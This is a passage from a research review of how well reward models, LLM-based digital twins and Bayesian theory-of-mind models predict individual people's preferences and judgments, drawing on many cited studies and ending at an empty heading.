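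Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested what trained models write rather than how well they predict. They trained models on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles. With one training method, a judging model chose a Llama model's summary over the human one 81.1% of the time on Reddit posts but 51.1% on news. With another method, the model did 15.4 points better on news than on Reddit. Before preference training, the model already had a 29-point gap between the two tasks, so a drop in performance on new material does not by itself show that the learned preferences failed to carry over.

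Reward models also often choose the wrong answer when the right one depends on the request, even if the request describes what is wanted. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used language models to write four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 questions, and then to write requests that each made one of the four the right choice. For a question about armed robbery, one request asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose the intended answer 49.27% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. In direct comparisons of two answers, the best score was 69.97%. Language models invented both the requests and the preferences, so the test measures how well reward models follow stated wishes, not how well they know any real person.

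In these tests, accuracy usually falls on unfamiliar material, though the drop ranges from nothing to a large part of the model's advantage over guessing. All the tests use pieces of text, and none measures how well a model predicts a particular person's judgment of an unprecedented event in her own life. They support the claim that preference models are less reliable away from their training data, but they can't show that the models must fail.

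### What a language model may already know about people

The strongest objection to all three arguments is that they assume a model trained only on recorded choices and ratings. That assumption fits the recommender that de Font-Reaulx takes from Spotify, but a modern reward model starts as a large language model. Before it is trained on any comparisons, it has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they want, what they fear and why they changed their minds. That text may include no scorpion breeder with an empty tank, but it may still include thousands of accounts of people finding lost pets. If the model has learned how reasons combine, it needs a precedent only for the kinds of reasons involved, not for the outcome itself. Such a model would be reasoning about people implicitly, and we could infer little about what it can predict from the fact that it is statistical.

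Some results fit this view. Le and colleagues suspected that training on comparisons was overwriting useful knowledge from the original language model, so they added a penalty for differing too much from that model. With the penalty, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 using labels from a weaker model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. But a Qwen model fell from 59.4% to 56.8% on the same test.

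Tests of taste in creative writing are just as mixed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of texts, matched so that models couldn't pick the better one by grammar, factual accuracy or length. Reward models that output only a score agreed with the human experts 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. One model that wrote out its reasoning before judging reached 81.8% on the English texts. The paper's summary gives this figure for reasoning reward models in general, but the three it tested averaged about 65% across English and Chinese. General-purpose language models averaged 53.9%, and those with extended reasoning did no better than the others. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

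Reasoning may also help less once the answers being judged begin to change. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of comparisons than those that gave only a verdict. But when researchers used both kinds to train chatbots, the verdict-only models usually produced better results.

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a language model reasons about a particular person or falls back on what people usually like. A useful experiment would ask the model to predict how specific people would judge outcomes that appeared after its training ended, then compare the predictions with those people's later judgments. It would also change one fact about a person, such as whether his scorpion is missing from its tank, and check whether the prediction changes when his judgment does.

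## Does more data about the one person repair the prediction?

Researchers have already run a large part of such an experiment. They give a language model, called a digital twin, hundreds of facts about a real person, ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Identifying the chooser barely improved the personalised reward models described earlier, but their only data about people were choices between pieces of text. A digital twin can use facts about someone's politics, finances, personality and family history, so it should be more likely to distinguish one person from another.

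### How a digital twin is built

Most digital twins need no special training. The developer puts the person's data into the prompt, adds an instruction to answer as that person, and asks the new question. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the data came from interviews. An automated voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and following up on what they said. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead used questionnaire answers from a public dataset, Twin-2K-500. More than 2,000 Americans each spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions, including personality scales, reasoning tests and choices about money. All of a participant's answers go into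 one prompt of about 128,000 characters.

The early results looked encouraging. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so both projects repeated some questions a few weeks later and measured the twins against the participants' own consistency. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the twins reach 85% of the participants' own accuracy. Park and colleagues reported 85% in 2024 for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Twin-2K-500 reported 88% for its twins.

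However, these percentages have a high baseline. In the current version of their paper, Park and colleagues report that participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers, and that picking the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3%. That method uses no information about the individual and still reaches 75% of the participants' own accuracy.

### The mega-study

To find out what the personal data add, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article and attitudes to hiring algorithms. The participants' twins, built on the language model GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

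The team used two main scores. The first, accuracy, is 1 minus the average miss as a fraction of the answer scale's range. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin misses by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The second is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each question. It is high if the people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers.

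| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, the full twins missed by about 1.5 points on average, and the same model with no personal data missed by about 1.6. The difference between the full twins and the demographic ones was small enough to be chance. Correlation improved more. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, a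 correlation of 0.2 is weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

Changing the model did not help much. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on Twin-2K-500, but ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down gave the best overall results, raising the correlation to 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

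The twins were also too alike, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins' answers were closer to the demographic twins' than to those of the people they were supposed to copy. Correlations were lower on questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation, and a valuation is that kind of judgment. Twins also tended to give correct answers to factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong.

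The default effect is people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but failed to reproduce one in a newly designed experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the classic result from its training text. If so, success on well-known experiments is little evidence of how well a twin would handle a situation nobody has written about.

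Other groups have found similarly weak correlations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six other models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.028.

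### Splitting an answer into its parts

Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study tested twins built from the same people's records, yet one made twins look nearly as reliable as the people themselves and the other made them look poor. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, trace the disagreement to the way each study kept score. They split every answer into four parts, shown here with invented numbers for a woman called Lena, who rates three things from 0 to 100:

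| Question | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Lena's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 50 | +5 | +25 | −5 | 75 |
| Coriander | 60 | +5 | −30 | +3 | 38 |
| Train travel | 70 | +5 | +5 | −4 | 76 |

The item mean is people's average answer to a question. Subtracting it from Lena's answers leaves her deviations, which are +25 for jazz, −22 for coriander and +6 for train travel. Part of each deviation is noise from things like a passing mood or a slip of the finger. Researchers ask the same questions again some weeks later to separate this noise from the stable part, which recurs. Two answers per question from Lena alone are too few to separate them reliably, but two rounds of answers from thousands of people show how large each part typically is.

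The stable part then splits in two. On average, Lena rates things 5 points higher than other people do, and this general tendency is the person signal. The rest, her particular liking for jazz and dislike of coriander, is the person-by-item signal. Someone who asks how one person would judge one specific outcome is mostly asking about this second signal.

Suppose a program predicts the item mean for everybody. It misses Lena's answers by 25, 22 and 6 points, or about 18 on average, so its accuracy is 82% even though it has no information about her. It would be just as accurate for a man who hates jazz and loves coriander to the same degree. Ahn and colleagues applied this method to Twin-2K-500 and found that the item mean reached 92.6% of the participants' own retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

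Correlations can mislead in the same way if researchers calculate them across one person's answers to many questions, as Park and colleagues did in 2024. Almost everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others, so a program can score well by predicting which questions those are. In the mega-study data, the twins' answers correlated with a participant's own at 0.35 on average by this method, while other people's average answers correlated at 0.415. Peng and colleagues instead calculated correlations across people for each question, so a program gets no credit for predicting the question's average answer for everybody.

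Ahn and colleagues then measured how much of the remaining variation the twins captured. They used 49 suitable questions from Twin-2K-500. Each of 2,057 participants had answered 37 of these questions on two occasions. The percentages in the second column are shares of the variance, a standard measure of spread, in people's deviations from the item means:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's own earlier answer |
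|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

A perfect twin would explain 61.2% of the variance, because the rest is noise that no method could predict. The actual twins explained 5.28%. They did best on the person signal, which is small, and missed nine tenths of the person-by-item signal. That signal is real and fairly stable, since a person's earlier answer to the same question recovers more than half of it despite the noise in that answer. The twins were not given those earlier answers, and someone predicting a person's view of an outcome that person has never met wouldn't have an earlier answer either.

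### The item mean as a rival

The item mean beat the language model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. The studies define accuracy differently, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the item mean | Variance around the item mean that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
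| Survey on the 2016 US election | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The top two rows are a better guide to how much a rich personal record can help prediction, because the election predictions come from GPT-3, now a very old model, and the SocSci210 predictions come from a fairly small one.

The comparison also favors the item mean, because it is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have. For a question that nobody has answered, a language model has to estimate the item mean itself, and it can do this reasonably well. Across the mega-study's questions, the twins' average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers. The twins predicted fairly well which statements people in general would agree with, but predicted much less accurately how any one person would differ from the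 average.

### More data, other methods

More personal data improved the predictions, but only slightly. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance around the item means with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record, which added hundreds of answers. The 4.4% reflects real information about individuals, because it fell to almost nothing in each of 10,000 reshufflings in which Ahn and colleagues gave each person's predictions to someone else in the same study. But it is still far below the share a perfect twin might explain, which is around 60%.

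The records contain more information than the language model used. For each question, Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression (a regression with a penalty on large weights) to some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers. It explained 9.0% of the variance in the mega-study, twice as much as the twins did, and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, nearly three times as much. Ahn and colleagues present this as a reference point, not a fair contest, because the twins had no access to other people's answers. But it shows that when many people have already answered a question, an ordinary statistical method can predict a person's answer from their record better than a language model that uses the record to imitate them.

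Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of human answers, made predictions about individuals worse. In the mega-study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the extra variation mostly did not match the actual differences between people. The person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance to 1.7%. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning a smaller model cut this figure from 5.7% to 0.5%.

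The results from SocSci210 suggest why. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in the 170 experiments it had trained on, but only 0.7% in 40 others. A model without this training explained 1.8% in those 40. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned things about particular questions that did not carry over to new ones.

A twin may also do better when its record covers something close to the new question. The person-by-item signal that the twins recovered was 13.4% of the variance on ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for government policies, but 0.4% on 29 questions outside that task, although people's stable differences on specific questions were about as large in both sets. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lacked relevant information for those 29 questions or the model failed to use it. Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted answers to a personality questionnaire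 almost as well from the facts most relevant to personality as from everything on record. But Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political questions than for others, so politics is not always easy to predict.

### Newer and more favourable results

The strongest case for rich data comes from Park and colleagues, who have rerun their twins on Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model in autumn 2026. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other, and then predicted each person's answers to the rest:

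| Method | Answers matched on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Here the twins clearly beat a method that ignores the individual. Interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between demographic guesses and the participants' own consistency. The choice of model explains only part of this, because a freely available model given the same material reached 69.0%. The survey questions are mainly about politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. People's opinions on these topics tend to go together, so a two-hour life story and dozens of other opinions provide many clues to a person's answers.

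The gain disappeared when the twins predicted what people would do with real money. In games where participants chose whether to share, trust or cooperate, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

Park and colleagues also compared their twins with statistical models trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. A set of decision trees, using demographic facts and the other survey answers, reached 72.6%. This beat the twin that had only survey answers and about equaled the one that also had the interview. Fine-tuning raised the freely available model from 69.0% to 75.2%, but its training included other people's answers to the questions it was tested on.

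Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three freely available models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, and tested the models on 183 further questions. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times the mega-study's average, and the best accuracy was 78.8%. One model's accuracy rose from about 65% with no personal data to 76% with the full record. Moving from demographic facts to the full record raised that model's accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest to predict and by 2.2 points on the easiest third.

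But many of those questions were about facts. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew them at random from the same survey that supplied the records. More than half concerned migration, housing or work, and only 3.8% concerned attitudes, values or personality. The researchers removed near-duplicate questions, but a person's answers about their job and home can still help predict other facts about their job and home. They also didn't compare the twins with the item mean. Their study shows that a long record can be very useful for predicting missing answers in the same record, which is easier than predicting how someone would judge something new.

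How developers present the record also matters. Twins in the German study were more accurate with the original questions and answers than with a written summary, which reduced "does not apply at all" on a six-point scale to "she does not". *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a way to reorganise the Twin-2K-500 record by selecting which of a person's answers to use for each kind of question. The method raised exact matches from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of human answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

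Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, rewrote each record as separate profiles of a person's background, way of making decisions and values. For 100 people, this improved accuracy by about 1.2 points over the raw record. Most of the gain came from the values profile, while the decision-making profile added nothing reliable overall. The improvement was concentrated in questions about prices, and the values profile drew on what participants had previously said they would pay, so the result may not support predicting people from their aims.

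People who differ most from the average remain the hardest to predict. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each user. Neither adding the posts nor using longer extracts consistently improved the predictions. GPT-4 missed people's scores for openness to experience by an average of 0.5 points on a five-point scale. It missed by about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest scores and by 0.2 for the quarter with the highest, which suggests that it rated most people as open. The models are old and the average user had written fewer than 900 words, so newer models with more text might do better. But in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that models treated invented characters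 as more alike when their descriptions were more detailed.

### New to the twin, but not to the world

The questions in these studies were new to the twins, but they dealt with matters that many people have faced and written about, such as sharing news, applying for jobs and trusting institutions. None of the studies tested an outcome without precedent, so the twins' failures don't show how badly they would do on one. The success of the item mean and the ridge regression doesn't carry over to such an outcome, because both need other people's answers to the same question.

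Suppose a man wants to predict what his sister would think of selling their mother's piano. He has no average of other people's ratings of the sale to use, and no data to fit a regression. A language model could still read about her circumstances and estimate how people would usually feel in them, but it is uncertain whether that estimate would be right for her. The same difficulty arises in predicting what one patient, rather than patients in general, would choose.

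The studies also leave theory of mind largely untested. The developers gave the model a record and told it to answer as the person, without having it work out the person's beliefs and aims first. Some prompts in the mega-study included instructions to reason step by step, but the resulting predictions explained no more of the variance than those from the best direct prompt. A model can reason at length without identifying the belief or aim that would determine this person's answer, so the result doesn't show how well predictions based on an explicit account of those beliefs and aims would do.

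## How does reasoning about beliefs and aims produce a prediction, and how reliable is it?

A predictor can also start with an explicit account of what someone wants and believes, and calculate how they would act or react. Since the late 2000s, psychologists have built models that do this, mostly to study how people understand one another. Most tests therefore measure whether a model's reasoning matches people's, and few measure whether its predictions are right.

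### Working backwards from an action

The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed the best-known version, Bayesian theory of mind. It assumes that people usually do what makes sense given their beliefs and desires. If Ben wants tuna and thinks a can contains tuna, he will probably take it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lets an observer reason in the opposite direction, from the action to what lies behind it:

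P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, which is how probable those beliefs and desires were before the person acted. The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each possible explanation, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

De Font-Reaulx illustrates the method with Ben's can of anchovies but gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. A stranger watching Ben assumes that one in five shoppers at this shelf wants anchovies and the rest want tuna. The stranger also assumes that about 5% of those who want tuna misread the label, and that shoppers who think the can holds what they want take it 90% of the time. Those who want tuna and read the label correctly are assumed to take it 1% of the time, perhaps as a favour to a neighbour.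 Ben's friend makes the same assumptions but knows that Ben hates anchovies, and so gives only a 1% chance that he wants them.

| Explanation | Chance that he takes the can | Stranger, before | Stranger, after | Friend, before | Friend, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants anchovies | 90% | 20% | 81% | 1% | 14% |
| He wants tuna and misread the label | 90% | 4% | 16% | 5% | 71% |
| He wants tuna and has another reason | 1% | 76% | 3% | 94% | 15% |

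For the stranger, the three products are 0.18, 0.036 and 0.0076, and the first makes up 81% of the total. The stranger would therefore predict that Ben will enjoy his lunch. The friend, who saw the same action but had a better prior, would predict that Ben will be annoyed when he opens the can.

Further evidence can make up for a poor prior. Suppose Ben looks at the can again and puts it back. If shoppers do that 80% of the time after misreading a label and 5% of the time otherwise, the stranger's estimate of the probability that Ben misread the label rises from 16% to 75%.

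### Reading a preference from a choice

A choice is better evidence of a preference when it has few other explanations. If Alice orders the only lunch box with an aubergine sandwich, she probably likes aubergine, but if that box is also the only one with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people allow for other explanations as Bayes's rule requires.

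Their model adds up the value of the sweets in each bag, then uses the same formula as McFadden's travel model to turn the totals into probabilities of choosing each bag. Working backwards from a choice gives the probable value of each sweet. In one of their examples, any kind of sweet is worth either one or two points to the person choosing, with a 40% chance that it is worth two. The person then picks a bag containing sweet X:

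| Bag chosen | Bags turned down | Chance that X is worth two points |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 40% |
| A and X | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A; B | 56% |

The choice in the top row gives no evidence about X, because both bags contain it. The evidence is strongest in the bottom row, where the person picked X by itself over two other bags.

85 students ranked 47 such choices, shown on cards. About half read that the items were sweets, and ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked X. The rest read that the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and ranked the choices by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The students' average ranking correlated with the model's at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, although Jern and colleagues had not fitted the model to the rankings.

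Someone who takes a single sweet X over a bag of four others must like X a great deal. If the options are shocks instead, the same choice reveals very little, because almost anyone would take one shock over four others. The model reproduces this difference once the values become negative, without a separate rule for unpleasant things.

The students might instead have used rules of thumb, such as counting how many sweets the person gave up. Jern and colleagues fitted a regression with ten such features to some of the choices and tested it on others. Its average correlation with the students' rankings was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, well below the Bayesian model's. But a regression that penalised large weights reached 0.88 for shocks, almost as high as the Bayesian model's correlation.

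Individual students also differed more than the averages suggest. A single feature predicted the rankings of 21 of the 39 students in the shock analysis better than the Bayesian model did. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp grouped these 39 students by how similar their rankings were. Two groups, totalling 20 students, matched one or other version of the Bayesian model. Rules of thumb fitted two smaller groups better, and ten students belonged to no group. People seem to reason backwards fairly consistently about sweets, but less so about the stranger choice between shocks.

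*The Child as Econometrician* (2014) finds that a similar model explains how children work out what someone likes from that person's choices. The children also expected those preferences to apply to new objects of the same kind, including hidden ones.

### From a choice to a reaction

Predicting how someone will judge an outcome also requires a step from their aims and beliefs to their reaction. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modelled both steps using Split or Steal, a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players talk in front of an audience and then secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

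The model uses a player's choice to infer how much she cares about money, about ending up with more than the other player, and about ending up with less. It also infers how much she cares what the audience will conclude about each of these motives, and how likely she thought her opponent was to split. It makes these inferences with the same formula that the stranger applied to Ben. The model then compares the result of the game with what the player wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it uses these comparisons to predict how strongly she feels each of 20 emotions. Houlihan and colleagues fitted this last step to predictions made by 554 people.

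The inference from the player's choice matters for predicting surprise. Suppose an observer assumes that a player gives her opponent a 50% chance of splitting. Players who split mostly expect the other player to split too, so after seeing her split, the observer might raise that figure to 80%. If the opponent then steals, the observer predicts that she will be very surprised, because on this estimate she thought stealing was only 20% likely. A model that skips the inference would leave the figure at 50% whatever she chose.

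Houlihan and colleagues tested the model by asking another 1,512 people to predict the emotions of 20 players, each introduced by a photo and a short description, usually of their job. They compared the full model with two simpler ones, one that inferred nothing from the player's choice and one that assumed players cared only about money. A value of 1 in the middle column of the table would mean that the model's predictions were identical to the observers'.

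| Model | Agreement with observers | Correlation for differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.47 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.11 |
| Players care only about money | 0.663 | 0.15 |

The model without the inference did noticeably worse on envy, surprise, relief, gratitude, pride and joy. The money-only model largely failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also did poorly on joy, because observers expected players who split the pot and took half to be about as happy as players who stole all of it.

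The right-hand column shows how well each model predicted how observers' predictions for a particular player differed from their predictions for players in general. For example, observers thought that a software engineer minded being taken advantage of more than a city councillor did, and they predicted that he would feel more envy if his opponent stole. The simpler models missed almost all such differences, although one of them still had an overall score of 0.762. As with digital twins, a model can score well overall and still fail to tell individuals apart. But the full model was given other observers' ratings of what each player valued and expected, so it did not have to work these out from a photo and a job.

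Houlihan and colleagues wanted to explain how people predict emotions, not to test whether those predictions are accurate. They made up the games by combining possible choices and pots, so there were no real reactions to compare the predictions with.

### How often the predictions are right

Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, compared predictions with real choices. They wrote plot summaries and made posters for 32 imaginary films, so nobody had seen or reviewed any of them. The films varied in whether they were positive or negative, historical or futuristic, and romantic or full of action. Participants watched a previous participant choose between pairs from 16 of the films, then predicted that person's choices among the other 16.

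The 49 people who completed the study were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical model that learned a weight for each feature from the same choices scored 59%, a difference small enough to be chance. A different group predicted the choices of a simulated person with fixed tastes and no lapses and was right 77% of the time, although this group also had keywords describing each film. The low score for predicting real people therefore seems to come partly from choices that followed no simple pattern. Observers also tended to do better when the model did, which suggests that they used the available evidence.

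A seven-point advantage over guessing is small, and much less than people's confidence about the cousin and the scorpion would suggest. But the task was difficult, because observers saw only a stranger's choices, could not ask for reasons, and had to predict mild preferences between films. When someone's aims strongly favor one outcome, as they do with a scorpion in the bedroom, a rough idea of those aims is enough to predict the person's judgment.

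### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

All these models assume that people act more or less sensibly on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that assumption. They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's errors and biases. Together they produce the person's policy π, or what the person would do in every situation:

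*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose an observer knows the whole of π and so can predict everything the person will ever do. Any reward function at all is still compatible with it, because some planner will turn that reward function into exactly this behaviour. Macron's cousin, for example, leaves the room when he sees a scorpion:

| What he values | How he acts on it | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| He dislikes scorpions | He does what serves his values | Leaves |
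| He likes scorpions | He does the opposite of what serves his values | Leaves |
| He has no values | He follows a fixed list of reactions | Leaves |

Watching him for longer would not help, since all three accounts predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account, as scientists usually do with rival explanations, fails here too. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

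Any account of the cousin has to generate all of his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The bottom row's account is barely longer than this minimum, because it adds only a statement that he values nothing. The top row's account must be longer to be realistic, because it has to separate what he wants from his biases. The middle row's account is about as long as the top row's, because reversing both the values and the planner takes only a couple of extra instructions. Preferring simpler accounts therefore favours the one with no values, and can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

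This part of the argument is not a complete proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would not happen in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

The result is a bigger problem for helping the cousin than for predicting him. All three accounts give the same predictions about everything he would do, including what he would say about a scorpion, but an assistant that acted on the account in the middle row would fill his bedroom with scorpions.

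Real observers know only some of the cousin's behaviour. A list of that behaviour gives them no basis for predicting how he would react to something new, but an account of his aims does. This is a practical reason to prefer an account that includes his aims, though it doesn't show that the account is true.

### Ways to narrow down the explanations

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that observers know a lot about people in general before they meet a particular person. Nobody seriously considers that the cousin might love scorpions and always act against his own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from behaviour alone. They claim that someone has to build such assumptions into a machine.

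Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took this approach with models that allow for false beliefs, poor planning and inconsistency over time. For example, a woman might set her alarm every evening for six the next morning, then turn it off without getting up. A model that treats her as sensible apart from random slips has trouble explaining why she makes the same slip every day, so it may infer that she doesn't want to get up. A model in which temptation grows stronger as it gets closer can explain both actions, and is consistent with her wanting to get up. But the researchers have to decide which weaknesses to include and how strong each is likely to be, so the inferences will still be wrong for someone who has an unusual weakness or lacks a common one.

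Another reply is that people can explain themselves. For most purposes, it is enough for Ben to say "I thought it was tuna". But speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. An observer can learn from Ben's explanation only by assuming that he is sincere and knows why he acted. Both assumptions are safe for a mistake about a can of fish, but less safe when the truth is embarrassing or dangerous, or when the person has never worked out their own reasons.

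An observer can also choose questions that help distinguish between the explanations. Offering Ben one can of anchovies or four cans of other fish would reveal more than watching him choose between two single cans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh about people who always choose what best serves their aims. Watching such a person in a wide enough range of situations reveals those aims, apart from the scale used to measure them. The result does not cover people who make systematic mistakes. If Ben always confuses the words for tuna and anchovies, he will make the same mistake in every test, and each new answer will make the observer more confident of the wrong conclusion.

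How quickly people answer can also help. A choice shows which option someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it, according to *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024). A quick choice suggests a strong preference, and a slow one suggests hesitation. Strength matters because judging an outcome includes judging how good or bad it is. But people can also be slow because a question is confusing, which is likely when it describes something they have never met.

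### Where statistics beat theorising

Psychologists have long had evidence that understanding an individual is a poor way to predict them. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgments about individuals with formulas that combined a few recorded facts, and the formulas usually did as well or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. One common explanation is that experts, unlike formulas, give the same fact different weights in different cases.

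Researchers derive such formulas from past cases with known results, such as whether paroled prisoners committed another crime. An unprecedented outcome has no such cases, so Meehl's comparison can't be run on it. Meehl himself described a situation in which people should overrule a formula. It predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone would reject the prediction, even if no one in the data had ever broken a leg. The scorpion breeder with an empty tank is a similar case.

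However, Meehl and his successors also warned that experts see exceptions like the broken leg far too often. This warning does apply to new outcomes, since a predictor who has only a theory to go on can always find a special circumstance that seems decisive. One safeguard is to write down the person's aims and beliefs, give each a number and combine them with a calculation, as in Ben's case. This makes the predictions consistent, as a formula would, but the numbers can still be wrong.

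Imagining an event can also be less useful than hearing from someone who has experienced it. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photo and read his profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were about half as far off. The women who saw the photo and profile were less accurate even though they were predicting their own enjoyment, and so knew the tastes involved better than any outside observer could.

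Such a report has to come from someone who has experienced the outcome. When nobody has, no better-informed method than theorising is available, but theorising can still be inaccurate. The women who relied on photos and profiles were imagining a familiar kind of event. Someone who imagines an unfamiliar one has less experience to draw on and may well do worse.

People can also predict wrongly because they assume that others share their tastes. In their film study, Vélez and colleagues tested whether observers' predictions followed the other person's earlier choices or the observers' own preferences. Many observers relied entirely on the other person's choices, but a smaller group seemed to rely entirely on their own tastes. A mixture of the two best explained the predictions of seven of the 49 observers. The method can't distinguish these strategies when the observer and the other person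 have similar tastes.

Using oneself as a guide works well when the other person is similar. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* makes a related point, that copying others can work for a learner who wants the same things, but inferring what lies behind their actions is more flexible when they want something different. A person who fears scorpions and assumes that others do too would be right about the cousin and wrong about the breeder. Wrongly assuming similarity can affect predictions about any outcome, because people always have their own reaction available. The error may be harder to notice when the outcome is new, since nobody else has reacted differently yet.

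### Where the beliefs and aims come from

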